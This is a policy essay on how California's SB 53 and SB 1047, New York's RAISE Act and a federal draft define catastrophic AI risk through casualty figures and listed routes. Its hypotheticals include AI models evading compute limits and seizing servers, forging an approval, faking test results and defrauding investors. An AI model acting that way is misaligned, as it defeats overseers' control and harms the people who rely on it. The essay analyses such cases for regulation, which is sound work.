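Enabling an attack means making it possible, or at least much easier, whereas a model can contribute to an attack that would have gone ahead anyway. If an attacker already has a workable plan for releasing a toxin, and a model's advice makes the plan more reliable, the advice has contributed to the deaths but may not have enabled them. SB 53's "materially contribute" test is therefore probably easier to meet than one that requires enabling. Goodwin's summary of the law replaces "materially contribute" with "could cause", which makes the required link sound closer than it is.

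The model must also contribute to enough of the harm to meet the law's threshold. Suppose a gang could have killed 40 people in one building with a toxin without help, and a model's advice lets it reach a second building, where another 20 die. The attack kills 60 people, but the model contributes only to the 20 deaths in the second building. SB 53 requires a contribution to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, so on the natural reading this attack falls short. If the advice had instead made the toxin deadlier in both buildings, the model could have contributed to all 60 deaths.

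### New York's rule for harm done by another person

The 2025 version of the RAISE Act used SB 1047's phrase, "caused or materially enabled", and added a rule for harm that an "intervening human actor" inflicted, such as a terrorist who had used the model. AGORA's copy shows that such harm counted only if it met all of these conditions:

- The developer's activities were a "substantial factor" in bringing it about.
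- The person's conduct was "reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence" of those activities.
- Better design, security measures or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or mitigated it.

The commentary *RTFB the RAISE Act* points out that these conditions applied in addition to "caused or materially enabled". "Substantial factor" probably excluded the least, since a model that materially enabled an attack will usually have been a substantial factor in it. The other two conditions could have excluded a lot of harm.

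Suppose a developer thinks there is a 2% chance that somebody will use its model for a mass poisoning next year. SB 53 could well cover this, because the risk is foreseeable and 2% is not trivial when so many lives are at stake. But something with a 2% chance is hard to call a "probable consequence" of releasing a model. On that reading, New York's definition would have excluded most unlikely disasters, even after they had happened, and unlikely disasters are much of what these laws are for. A judge might have avoided this result by considering misuse in general, since some of a popular model's users will almost certainly try to misuse it.

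The condition about prevention made the developer's fault part of the definition of harm. The table below shows how the three texts would apply to a toxin attack that kills 120 people, enough to meet any of their casualty figures. In this example, the model gave expert-level help, and the attack was foreseeable and, to meet New York's test, probable.

| What happened | SB 1047 | RAISE Act, 2025 version | SB 53 |
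|---|---|---|---|
| The model solved a problem the attacker could not, and the developer had left out a standard safeguard | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| The model solved the problem, but the attacker got past every safeguard a developer could reasonably have used | Counts | Doesn't count | Counts |
| The attacker had a workable plan, and the model made it more reliable | Doubtful | Doubtful | Probably counts |
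| The model only corrected the spelling in the attacker's notes | Doesn't count | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |

SB 1047 also took the developer's fault into account, but through a duty to take "reasonable care". That seems a better place for it. In the second case, the developer may have done nothing wrong, but 120 people still died, and the public has more reason to know about a danger that no reasonable safeguard can stop.

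New York dropped this rule when it adopted California's wording in 2026. The amended text from the New York State Senate still lets a large developer argue that another person or factor was responsible for a harm. That argument will seldom matter, because the amended act's penalties are mainly for failing to publish, report or follow a safety framework, and a developer can commit any of those violations without having caused a death.

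### One incident or many?

SB 53's casualty figure covers deaths from a single incident. If a flaw in a model lets 60 unconnected people get expert help with a chemical weapon, in separate conversations, and each of them kills one person, none of the deaths counts towards the figure because no incident has more than one victim. If the same flaw in the same model lets one person get the same help and kill 60 people with a single release of a toxin, all of the deaths count.

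The wording makes it difficult to argue that the 60 separate deaths also came from one incident, the release of a flawed model. The incident must be one in which a model does a listed thing, and releasing a model is something the developer does. The deaths from one incident can still be spread over time and distance. If one release of a virus starts an epidemic that kills people in 30 countries over two years, the deaths all arise from that release.

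Neither SB 1047 nor the 2025 RAISE Act had a single-incident rule.

The rule is hardest to apply to an automated campaign against many victims. Suppose somebody tells a model to steal as much money as it can and then leaves it alone. Over six weeks, the model breaks into 400 companies and takes $3 million from each. It rewrites its attack code three times, and each of the four versions hits 100 companies.

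| How a court might count | Incidents | Loss in each | Exceeds $1 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for each victim | 400 | $3 million | No |
| One for each version of the code | 4 | $300 million | No |
| One for the whole campaign | 1 | $1.2 billion | Yes |

Legislators deleted "scheme, or course of conduct" from the July draft of the bill, so a judge could infer that they did not want separate thefts to be added together.

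There is still a decent argument for counting the campaign as one incident. Courts have faced a similar problem in insurance, where many policies limit the payment for each "occurrence". To decide what counts as one occurrence, courts often look for a single underlying cause. Here, one instruction set off all 400 thefts, and no person made any further decisions. The model made many decisions, but counting those would lead to strange results, because 400 copies of a model can each decide to attack a different company in the same second.

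A court is more likely to treat several attacks as one incident if they share a starting point and a method and happen close together. The argument for a single incident is weak here because the campaign lasted six weeks and used four versions of the code. It would be strong if the same thefts had all happened in one night.

This uncertainty gives developers less leeway than it might seem when they assess a new model. A model that can rob 400 companies one after another can probably also attack a supplier they all depend on, and that attack would be one incident however a court counts.

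### What does "involving" mean?

SB 53 requires the harm to arise from an incident "involving a frontier model doing" one of the listed acts. It doesn't expressly require that act to have caused the harm.

Suppose a model running a chemical plant gets around a limit on its computing power, which is control evasion. During the same shift, it misreads a pressure gauge and opens the wrong valve, releasing gas that kills 60 people. The extra computing power had nothing to do with the mistake.

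On a loose reading, the deaths count because they arose from one incident, the incident involved a model evading control, and the model materially contributed to the deaths by opening the valve. On a strict reading, they don't count because they came from an honest mistake and the evasion happened to occur on the same shift.

SB 53's wording gives the loose reading some support. SB 1047 covered casualties and damage "resulting from" cyberattacks or a model's criminal conduct. SB 53 drops that phrase, though it uses causal language elsewhere in the same sentence, in "materially contribute" and "arising from". Judges often assume that a change of wording is deliberate.

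The list makes more sense on the strict reading, which requires the listed conduct to have caused the harm. Otherwise, an ordinary accident could legally count as a catastrophe because the model also engaged in unrelated conduct on the list. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* also interprets similar language strictly, describing a federal proposal as covering harm "from a model" that helps make a weapon, conducts a cyberattack or takes harmful action without oversight.

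A court could adopt a middle reading that requires the listed conduct to have played a real part in the harm, even if something else was the immediate cause. The deaths at the chemical plant would then not count. In the bridge case, the model forged a second engineer's approval. The collapse would count if that engineer would probably have caught the wrong load calculation, because the forgery removed a check that could have saved 60 people. If the engineer would have missed the error too, the forgery made no difference, and the collapse would count only on the loose reading.

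## Which disasters reach the figure but fail the route?

The eight hypothetical disasters below are each large enough to exceed the casualty or dollar figure in SB 1047, SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act.

- An AI agent at a software company writes and sends out a faulty update, which halts millions of computers and destroys $2 billion of data. The event resembles the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024.
- A model gives doctors in one hospital system the wrong dose for a heart drug. They follow its advice, and 60 patients die.
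- A hacker follows a model's precise instructions for breaking into the controls of a power grid, and wrecks $2 billion of equipment.
- An AI agent that is raising money for an investment fund invents the fund's past returns. It takes $1.2 billion from investors, and nobody at the fund reads its messages.
- A man plans a nerve-agent attack with a model's help, and 80 people die or suffer serious injuries. The model solved a technical problem that he couldn't have solved from public sources.
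- A model gets round a limit on its computing power and takes over servers that belong to a city's ambulance service. It only wanted the extra capacity, but the dispatch system fails and 60 people die waiting.
- A political group has a model write false stories about a minority and spreads them online. The stories set off a riot that kills 60 people.
- A model designs and runs the controls of a chemical plant. It sets the maximum safe pressure too high, and the plant explodes, killing 60 people.

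To test the routes alone, we assume that all three texts cover the models, that each model contributed materially to the harm, that the harm was foreseeable and happened in California, and that no exclusion applies. We also assume that 60 casualties are "mass casualties" under SB 1047. The dollar losses are all destroyed or stolen property, so it doesn't matter whether lost profit counts. SB 1047's $500 million threshold would have risen with inflation every year from 2026, as AGORA's copy shows, but not by enough to change any of these results.

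| Disaster | SB 1047 | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty update | Uncertain | No | No | The agent made an honest mistake, so only SB 1047's catch-all clause could cover it. |
| Wrong doses | Uncertain | No | No | Mistaken advice isn't murder or assault, but 60 deaths might be grave enough for the catch-all clause. |
| Power grid | Yes | No | Uncertain | A person carried out the attack, so the federal bill applies only if the model helped with a "cyber weapon". |
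| Investment fraud | Yes | Probably | Probably | Taking money by lying is theft by false pretense, but a court might treat each investor's loss as a separate incident. |
| Nerve agent | Yes | Yes | Yes | The model gave expert help with a chemical weapon that the attacker couldn't get elsewhere. |
| Ambulance service | Probably | Yes | Yes | The model evaded control, and under SB 1047 taking over the servers would probably be a crime. |
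| Riot | Uncertain | No | No | People ran the campaign, and propaganda isn't one of the listed weapons. |
| Plant explosion | Uncertain | No | No | The model made a design error while doing its assigned job. |

SB 53 covers the nerve-agent attack, the ambulance failure and probably the fraud. The FRONTIER Act covers the same three and perhaps the attack on the grid. SB 1047 doesn't clearly exclude any of the eight, mostly because of its catch-all clause. Without that clause, it would clearly exclude the update and the riot.

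### Mistakes on the job

In the cases of the update, the wrong doses and the plant explosion, a model did ordinary work badly. California's legislators had this sort of failure in mind, at least in general terms, because their findings in SB 53, which AGORA reproduces, express concern about catastrophic risks from "both malicious uses and malfunctions". But a malfunction counts under the definition only if the model also does something on the list, most likely control evasion. The update would count if the agent had faked the results of a required test to meet its deadline, as with the forged approval in the bridge case.

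SB 1047's item on crimes also covered gross negligence, so it might cover the plant. It wouldn't cover the update, because destroying data through carelessness, even gross carelessness, generally isn't a crime. The wrong doses are harder to classify. A doctor who checks each dose is overseeing the model, but if the hospital has told its doctors to accept whatever the model recommends, their oversight is probably "limited" enough for SB 1047.

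Two disasters with the same death toll can carry different reporting duties. Under SB 53, a developer that discovers a critical safety incident posing an imminent risk of death must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. The ambulance failure qualifies as a critical safety incident because a loss of control killed people, so the deadline would apply if the dispatch system were still down. The wrong doses don't qualify, so SB 53 wouldn't require the developer to report them even while the model went on recommending them, though other laws might.

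The same gap would have a different effect under the U.S. House of Representatives bill. Licensed outside organisations would assess whether the very largest developers have reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. For a model that designs chemical plants, the assessors could count the value of all the plants that work. But they couldn't count the most obvious danger, an explosion like this one, as a catastrophic risk, because it wouldn't happen by a route the bill lists.

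### People with a model's help

Whether a law covers the attack on the grid can depend on the attacker's method. Suppose the attacker had caused the same blackout by using a model to plan a rifle attack on the grid's substations. Rifle fire isn't a cyberattack, so SB 1047's item on critical infrastructure wouldn't apply, and only the catch-all clause could cover the attack. A rifle isn't a cyber weapon either, so the answer under the FRONTIER Act would change from "uncertain" to "no". SB 53 excludes both versions, but it would cover the original attack if the hacker had told the model to break into the grid and then left it unsupervised.

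The nerve-agent attack counts under all three texts only because of the kind of help the model gave. If the model had only drawn up a timetable and found a van to rent, the help would not be expert-level and any travel website could have provided it, so SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act would probably exclude the attack. Under SB 1047, it would be hard to argue that a timetable "materially enabled" a chemical attack.

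The riot is the least certain of the eight disasters under SB 1047. Some of the bill's critics feared that officials would use the catch-all clause against political misinformation. Sixty deaths would make such a case easier to bring than a few offensive posts, but a court would still have to decide whether the stories or the rioters caused the deaths. Free speech protections would make the court reluctant to blame the stories.

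The answer could change if the model had run the campaign alone. SB 1047 expressly covered an AI that solicited a crime. Under SB 53, the strongest case would be an unsupervised model that urged a crowd to kill particular people. A human who did that could be guilty of murder, so the model's conduct would meet the crime-equivalence test. Spreading false stories that make people angry falls well short of that, even if the violence was predictable.

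### Agents acting alone

The investment fraud easily fits the routes, because the agent invented the returns and took the money. Any doubt comes from the single-incident rule, and there would be little if all the investors had relied on one false prospectus that the agent sent out on one morning. If the agent had instead spread a false rumour that cut the value of a company's shares by $1.2 billion, the equity exclusion would rule out the loss. The agent also might not have committed anything like theft, because it took nothing from anyone.

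The ambulance failure is an accident in the sense that harming people was never the model's goal, but that makes no difference under SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act. The failure counts even on the strict reading of "involving", because the people died as a result of the evasion. Kelley reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wants containment language in the FRONTIER Act. That language might prevent an escape, but this row of the table would still be a "yes".

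### How high would the figure have to be without the routes?

The table shows which disasters the routes exclude but doesn't measure how much difference the exclusions make. One way to estimate that is to imagine a law with no routes, which counts every disaster above a set casualty figure, and work out how high that figure would have to be for the law to count the same number of disasters as SB 53.

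The answer depends on how quickly disasters become rarer as they get bigger. There is no good record of this for AI, but there is one for terrorism. *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (Clauset, Young and Gleditsch, 2007) analysed 10,878 attacks since 1968 that killed or injured at least one person. It found that the larger attacks follow a power law, so each doubling in size reduces the number of attacks by the same proportion.

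The number of events above size *x* is proportional to *x* to the power of minus *a*, so a larger *a* means that big events are rarer compared with small ones. For deaths, Clauset and colleagues found an exponent of 2.38, but this describes how often attacks of a given size occur. The exponent for all attacks above that size is one less, so *a* is about 1.4. About 38% of the attacks that kill at least a given number of people kill at least twice that number.

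Now suppose that a share *q* of the disasters above 50 casualties fit one of the routes. The equivalent figure, *y*, is the one that leaves the same number of disasters without any routes:

> *q* × 50^(−*a*) = *y*^(−*a*)
>
> *y* = 50 × *q*^(−1/*a*)

If 1 disaster in 100 fits a route and *a* is 1.4, then *y* is 50 times about 26.8, or roughly 1,340. The table gives *y* for other values.

| Share of disasters that fit a route | *a* = 1.4 | *a* = 1 |
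|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 82 | 100 |
| 1 in 10 | 260 | 500 |
| 1 in 100 | 1,340 | 5,000 |

If half of all disasters fit a route, requiring one has little more effect than a modest increase in the figure. If only 1 in 100 does, the requirement has the same effect as raising SB 53's figure from 50 into the thousands, at least by this measure.

The column for *a* = 1 also roughly matches attacks in members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, for which Clauset and colleagues found that *a* was about 1.02. Attacks there were less common but tended to be more severe. When severe events make up a larger share of the total, legislators have to raise the figure further to remove the same proportion.

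SB 53 counts serious injuries as well as deaths, but using total casualties instead of deaths alone makes little difference. With all deaths and injuries included, *a* is 1.48, and the equivalent figures are about 240 for 1 in 10 and 1,120 for 1 in 100. That curve fits attacks with at least 47 casualties, so the law's threshold of 50 is only just within its range.

### Where the estimate breaks down

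These numbers illustrate how a filter compares with a higher figure, but their biggest problem is that nobody knows *q* for AI. To find it, researchers would need to count the large disasters that frontier models had helped to cause, and then count how many of those came by a listed route. The eight disasters above can't be used to estimate *q*. SB 53 covers about three of them, but they were invented to test the edges of the routes, and a different eight could have produced almost any fraction. The share of all the world's disasters that fit a route would also be the wrong measure, because the material contribution requirement already excludes those that have nothing to do with a frontier model, such as most shipwrecks and earthquakes.

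From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must report each year to the legislature and the governor on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. Those reports could eventually show how many disasters fit a route, but not how many failed to fit, because developers don't have to report disasters like the faulty update or the wrong doses.

The share may also rise with the size of the disaster. A nerve agent or an engineered virus can kill far more people than a dosing error in one hospital system, so a disaster with 5,000 victims may be more likely to fit a route than one with 51. The terrorism data give some support for this. For chemical and biological attacks, *a* is only 0.5, compared with 1.48 for all attacks. If both curves held, the share of attacks involving these weapons would rise almost in proportion to the number of casualties. A share of 1 in 100 for attacks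 above 50 casualties would become nearly 1 in 10 for those above 500.

That evidence is thin, though, because the database contains only 19 chemical and biological attacks, and one of them, the sarin attack in Tokyo, accounts for about 96% of their casualties. Clauset and colleagues warn that the recorded toll for Tokyo is too high. It is still plausible that weapons matter more among the largest disasters, but the 0.5 deserves little trust.

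AI disasters might not follow the terrorist pattern. An attacker usually strikes one place at a time, whereas thousands of copies of a model can make the same mistake on the same day. This could make very large events more common relative to small ones, which would lower *a*. The results are sensitive to *a*. With *a* = 0.7, a filter that lets through 1 disaster in 100 would be equivalent to a figure of about 36,000. The results also depend on how people count events. The terrorism database lists the attacks of 11 September 2001 as three events, one for each location, while a court applying SB 53 might well treat them as a single incident.

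Even if *a* and *q* were known exactly, the two kinds of law would cover the same number of disasters but not the same ones. A law with a figure of 1,340 and no routes would count a plant explosion that killed 2,000 people but not the nerve-agent attack with 80 victims. SB 53 would count the attack but not the explosion. People who care mainly about the very worst outcomes might therefore prefer the higher figure, unless they believe that nearly all of those outcomes would come by a listed route.

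SB 53 mainly requires developers to assess risks in advance, but the calculation also treats the law as if it sorted disasters after they happened. One model can pose many different risks. If a developer can foresee 20 separate ways in which its model might cause more than 50 casualties, and each has an independent 1 in 10 chance of fitting a route, there is about an 88% chance that at least one fits, which would mean the model poses a catastrophic risk. With a 1 in 100 chance for each, the figure is about 18%. A route requirement that excludes nine disasters in ten may therefore exempt very few models, and its main effect would be on which of a model's dangers the developer has to write about.

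## How far do the routes answer the charge that the figures are too low?

Nobody seems to have set out the full case that the figures are too low in one place. Critics of SB 1047 usually raised it while arguing about something else, and they didn't always get the numbers right. In *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill (from my email)* (2024), a short piece on the blog Marginal Revolution, the policy analyst Dean Ball complained that the bill referred to models that commit crimes on their own and cause "tens of millions in damage", but the bill's figure was $500 million.

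The AI researcher Quintin Pope made the point more directly that spring. He argued that $500 million is very little compared with a whole economy, so any open AI model that benefits many people will also have side effects that cost more than that.

Other people have made the figures look worse by quoting them without the routes. When the State Assembly passed SB 1047, Fortune (2024) described the bill as a guard against "severe harm" such as mass casualties or property damage above $500 million. The short summary in *Guide to SB 1047*, which strongly supported the bill, also leaves out the routes. Someone who read only these versions could reasonably think that a plane crash would count.

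The charge combines four complaints:

- Ordinary accidents would count as catastrophes.
- Fifty deaths is not a catastrophe of the kind that legislators used to justify these laws.
- Low figures give developers too much to do.
- Generous accounting can push almost any loss past a dollar figure.

### Ordinary accidents

The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration counted 27 weather and climate disasters in 2024 that each cost the country at least $1 billion. SB 53 would exclude a hurricane even without its routes, because a frontier model must have contributed materially to the harm. So the routes matter only for accidents that a model helped to cause.

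Suppose a model tells an airline's engineers the wrong interval for inspecting part of a plane's tail, they follow the advice, and a plane crashes and kills 120 people. The model contributed to more than double the number of deaths needed to meet the casualty figure. But wrong maintenance advice isn't help with a weapon, a cyberattack, one of the named crimes or an escape from anybody's control, so SB 53 doesn't count the crash, and the FRONTIER Act wouldn't either. For accidents like this one, the routes are a good answer to the critics.

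The routes answer the charge less well when agents do more of the work, because more accidents may then fit the control evasion route. Suppose an agent gets round some limit in 2% of its jobs, usually harmlessly, and 50 such jobs lie behind a typical large accident. If the jobs are independent, the chance that at least one of them involved an evasion is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. On a loose reading of "involving", nearly two-thirds of these accidents would therefore fit a route. Far fewer would fit if the evasion must have played a real part in the harm. The 2% is invented, but the example shows how much the share of accidents that fit a route can depend on the reading of "involving".

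SB 1047's catch-all clause was a bigger weakness. In *SB 1047: California's Recipe For AI Stagnation* (2024), the law professor Jess Miers criticised this "broad catch-all provision" and predicted that developers would struggle to rule out hazards they hadn't foreseen. Her article was partly out of date, since legislators had already removed the "positive safety determination" that she attacked, but the catch-all clause remained. She was right that it made the list hard to rely on, because a grave enough accident might have counted without fitting any named route.

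Some supporters saw this problem too. A 2024 suggestion would have limited the clause to acute, concentrated harm and stated that it didn't cover scattered losses, such as occasional medical mistakes by a generally useful model. This would have excluded the scattered mistakes, but probably not the plane crash, which is acute and concentrated. The final text had no such limit.

### Is 51 casualties a catastrophe?

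The Vox article *What is the worst-case scenario for AI?* (2025) describes catastrophic risks as disasters that could "plausibly threaten human civilization at local, national, and global levels". Its next paragraph explains that SB 53 sets the threshold at more than 50 casualties or over $1 billion in damage. The article acknowledges that the meaning of the term is "up for debate", but SB 53's threshold is much lower than the article's description suggests. An attack that injured 51 people would meet the threshold and be terrible for a city, but it would not threaten civilisation.

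The routes don't change the size of a harm. The death toll is the same whether 51 people die in a nerve-agent attack or a bridge collapse. The routes therefore answer the charge that the figures are too low only if the cause of a harm helps make it catastrophic.

There is a decent argument that the figures are not too low. A cyberattack that does $500 million of damage may be tolerable as a single event, but a model that can carry out one such attack can carry out another. A bridge collapse, by contrast, doesn't give anyone the power to bring down more bridges. On this view, the harm matters partly as evidence of what the model can do, and the figure marks the point where that evidence becomes alarming.

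Some causes are also much more likely than others to produce a far larger disaster. The terrorism data that Clauset, Young and Gleditsch analysed give a rough idea of the difference. If the number of attacks above a given size follows a power law with exponent *a*, the share of attacks above 50 casualties that also exceed 5,000 is 100^(−*a*). That share is about 1 in 900 for attacks of all kinds (*a* = 1.48) and 1 in 10 for chemical and biological attacks (*a* = 0.5). The second estimate is unreliable because it rests on very few attacks. Still, the cause of a 51-casualty event is at least plausibly a strong indicator of how much worse the next one could be.

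Even Ball, who attacks nearly everything in SB 1047 in his essay *California's Effort to Strangle AI* (2024), accepted part of this. In an aside, he asks whether we wouldn't be "quite concerned" if a model acting on its own did $50 million of damage, a tenth of the bill's figure. A $50 million warehouse fire barely makes the national news, so the worry must come from how the damage happened.

The best objection is that the listed routes don't match the causes the argument relies on, which are repetition and the chance of something much worse. If a model gives the same wrong dose in 5,000 hospitals, the error repeats much faster than any terrorist could repeat an attack, and nobody has to ask for it, but SB 53 doesn't count it. An agent that cheats investors out of $1.2 billion does fit a route, even though the loss is limited by how much money the investors have.

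Defenders can reply that people usually try to stop a dosing error once they notice it, whereas an attacker, or a model evading control, may resist their efforts to stop the harm. This argument is strong for the weapons route, most cyberattacks and the more serious kinds of control evasion, but much weaker for a one-off fraud.

The routes only partly answer this complaint, and "catastrophic" is still a stretch for an event near the bottom of the range. The name is part of the problem, since it would be hard to object that 51 casualties is too few if the drafters had called the same thing a "serious AI risk".

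### What does a low figure add to a developer's work?

The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group that had opposed SB 1047 in committee, argued in *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* that the bill would make developers "imagine every conceivable negative outcome" of anyone using their tools. Ball gave a good example, in which he posed as the IT director of a wastewater plant and got GPT-4 to write an email asking the plant's staff to reset their passwords. A hacker would only need to add a malicious link. Ball asked how a developer could rule out that such an email would help somebody attack the plant, and compared that demand to asking Apple to guarantee that nobody will do serious harm with a MacBook.

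SB 53's routes deal well with the email. A person planned the attack and did the technical work, so it isn't an unsupervised cyberattack. The developer therefore needn't treat it as a catastrophic risk, however much damage it does. The developer still has to consider whether its model could run the whole attack alone, but that is much easier than imagining every email a criminal might want.

The figure also has no effect on which companies the law covers. According to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), potentially the most widespread error about SB 1047 is the claim that it applied directly to startups, small businesses and academics. The California State Assembly's privacy committee made the same point in its analysis, calling the requirements "not onerous" partly because they affected only models that cost over $100 million in computing power to train.

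Under SB 53, coverage depends on computing power and revenue, so raising the casualty figure would not release any company from the law. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the threshold of 10^26 operations includes later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. A developer with a model above that threshold and $400 million in annual revenue doesn't have to publish a safety framework, whether the casualty figure is 5 or 5,000.

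A computing threshold can miss risky models. Carnegie Endowment (2025) pointed out that the latest models from the Chinese company DeepSeek fell below it, even though US government testing found them far easier to hijack than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Starting in 2027, California's technology department must report each year on whether to update the thresholds for models and developers. A critic who thinks the law covers the wrong companies should object to those thresholds rather than to the 50-casualty figure.

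The figure and the routes affect what a large developer has to assess. According to the law firm ZwillGen, every covered developer must publish basic facts about a new frontier model when releasing it, such as the model's intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, and say whether outside evaluators took part. They can include all this in the system card they would probably publish anyway.

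Developers seem to organise this work mainly by route. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025 to comply with SB 53, covers cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control. These correspond fairly closely to the statute's list. For weapons, the CB-1 and CB-2 thresholds in Anthropic's system card concern how much a model helps people with different levels of skill, and the company tests for that without first estimating how many people an attack would hurt.

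The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework uses both approaches. It tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and it defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. OpenAI published this version before SB 53 became law, and the framework's dollar figure is more than a hundred times California's. That gives some support to the view that 51 casualties is a low bar for a catastrophe, although a company choosing its own bar has an obvious reason to set it high.

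SB 53 leaves room for these different approaches. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement the law, explains that SB 53 leaves companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies verify their claims. The report treats how detailed the frameworks should be as one of the choices California must make early. Ball was on the report's advisory group.

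If developers test by route, lowering the figure adds less work than critics fear. A company that wants to know whether its model can help a novice grow a dangerous virus has to run much the same trial whether the law's casualty figure is 50 or 5,000. Its hacking tests also stay the same whatever the dollar figure, because they measure what the model can break into, not what the damage would cost to repair. Removing a whole route would save far more work than raising the casualty figure a hundredfold.

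The low figure does create some extra work. Many chemical attacks would hurt 60 or 100 people but not 5,000, and a developer could ignore most of them if the number were higher. The same is true of large thefts. This still doesn't look like a heavy burden for a company with more than $500 million in revenue, especially since the law requires it only to assess and disclose these dangers, not to eliminate them. In AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow.

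The complaint was more serious against SB 1047, which could have kept a model off the market.

### Can accountants reach $1 billion too easily?

Pope feared that SB 1047 would effectively ban any new open model that was better than the existing ones, even if it made no crimes worse. The FBI had put losses from internet crime at about $12.5 billion for 2023. If 5% of cybercriminals used whichever open model was best at the time, and did an average share of the damage, their crimes would cost $625 million a year, above the bill's $500 million threshold.

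This calculation adds up thousands of unrelated crimes and attributes the whole loss to the model. SB 1047 didn't allow either step under its named routes. The cyberattacks had to hit critical infrastructure, and the March version that Pope read counted damage from a single incident or "multiple related incidents". The harm also had to be significantly more difficult to cause without a covered model. Pope's total could have counted only under the catch-all clause, if a court treated ordinary fraud as comparable in severity to an attack on the power grid merely because the sums were similar.

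SB 53 blocks the calculation even more firmly, but mostly through its single-incident and material contribution rules. The routes help by excluding crimes that a person supervises, but much about other crimes remains open to argument.

Imagine that a model with nobody overseeing it breaks into a health insurer and copies the records of 50 million people. This is clearly an unsupervised cyberattack, so the routes have nothing more to say. Whether it reaches the figure depends on the price of a record:

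| Value of the loss per record | Total | More than $1 billion? |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | $250 million | No |
| $20 | $1 billion | No, but one more dollar would do it |
| $50 | $2.5 billion | Yes |

The insurer might say the loss is close to nothing, since it still has all its records. A lawyer for the patients might say $50 is too low for somebody's medical history. The statute sets no price and doesn't settle whether copying data is a loss of property. The routes reduce the number of incidents where this dispute can arise, but they don't help resolve it.

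It also matters who estimates the harm. Under SB 53, the developer makes the first estimate and has every reason to keep it low, so overcounting is a smaller danger there than undercounting. SB 1047 would have given the state's Attorney General the power to sue, and an official who wanted to stop a release would have had an incentive to overcount. The FRONTIER Act would create a similar incentive for the Secretary of Commerce, whose power to suspend a model depends on the same kind of estimate.

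Inflation will also make $1 billion easier to reach. SB 1047 would have adjusted its figure every year, but SB 53 doesn't. If prices rise by 3% a year, $1 billion in ten years will buy about as much as $744 million does now. The routes can't correct for that either, although a future legislature easily could.

### The same figures, attacked as too high

In October 2026 people began criticising the figures as too low. Anthropic had been showing members of Congress a draft federal bill, and Politico obtained a copy. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reports that the bill would let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge to suspend a model that posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The harm would have to come from a model that created or released a biological weapon, evaded its developer's controls or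 conducted a cyberattack.

A petition on the campaign site Civic Shout, *Tell Congress*, objects to making officials wait for a threat to more than 50 people before they can block a model. It explains that the figure refers to predicted deaths, not actual ones, but still calls the standard "outrageous". Novara Media's *Rogue AI Must Threaten 50 Lives Before Being Shut Down, Anthropic Suggests* (2026) reports that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz called the conditions for intervention an "absurdly high bar". Officials would have to show that the threat was imminent and that nothing else could prevent the catastrophe. The article quotes the draft's definition only as far as "a single incident", the point after which California's text lists the routes.

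Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the language was "pulled directly from existing standards in California law" and would not stop the government from using its other powers. He also accepted that it might be time to re-evaluate the thresholds. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company will revise the draft.

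Cimino was right that the figures came from California, but they serve a different purpose there. In SB 53, a lower figure means that companies must write about more dangers. In a bill that limits when the government may block a model, a lower figure gives the government more power and the developer less protection. Somebody could consistently think that 50 casualties is low enough to be a nuisance in SB 53 and far too high in the other bill.

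The routes also work differently in a blocking law. They should please people who find 50 too low, because they exclude accidents, but they give people who find 50 too high another reason to complain. An official who can show that 500 people are about to die must also show that they will die in one of the listed ways. The FRONTIER Act uses a single definition for both purposes, so its sponsors have to satisfy both groups with the same number.

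### Taking away half of the definition

Another way to judge what the routes do is to remove them, then restore them and remove the figure instead. The table keeps SB 53's other conditions and assumes that every case meets them.

| Case | SB 53 | Routes without a figure | Figure without routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model gives expert help with a nerve agent that could kill three people at most | No | Yes | No |
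| An agent gets round its spending cap and wastes $40,000 | No | Yes | No |
| An unsupervised agent steals $900 from a pensioner | No | Yes | No |
| Wrong maintenance advice brings down a plane with 120 people on board | No | No | Yes |
| A model acting alone destroys $2 billion of data in one attack | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Without the figure, the law would count a wasted $40,000 as a catastrophic risk. Developers would have to report so many minor evasions and petty thefts that the important reports would be hard to find. Dropping the figure would matter less for weapons, because a model that can give expert help with a small nerve-agent attack can often help with a bigger one. It would also make the law easier to apply, which is roughly why the Future of Life Institute wanted to drop the $500 million figure from SB 1047.

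Without the routes, the critics would be right about ordinary accidents. The plane crash would count, and so would a collapsed bridge or a faulty software update, if a frontier model had contributed materially. Legislators could exclude most of these by raising the figure, but they might have to raise it into the thousands to cover as few disasters as SB 53 does, and the law would then no longer cover the smaller weapons attacks.

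The routes exclude accidents and mistaken advice, and the figure then excludes minor thefts and evasions. The figure excludes comparatively little under the weapons route. A legislature might therefore set a separate figure for each route, perhaps none for CBRN weapons and a high one for theft. SB 1047 began with different tests for weapons and for the other routes, but SB 53 applies the same figures to all of them.

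### Two European designs

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has such risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the EU can also designate smaller models directly.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide from July 2025, explains how developers can meet these duties. It names four risks: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. It gives no casualty or euro figures. Developers must also look for other systemic risks, and they decide for themselves what level of risk is unacceptable, mostly by describing the capabilities a model would need to reach it.

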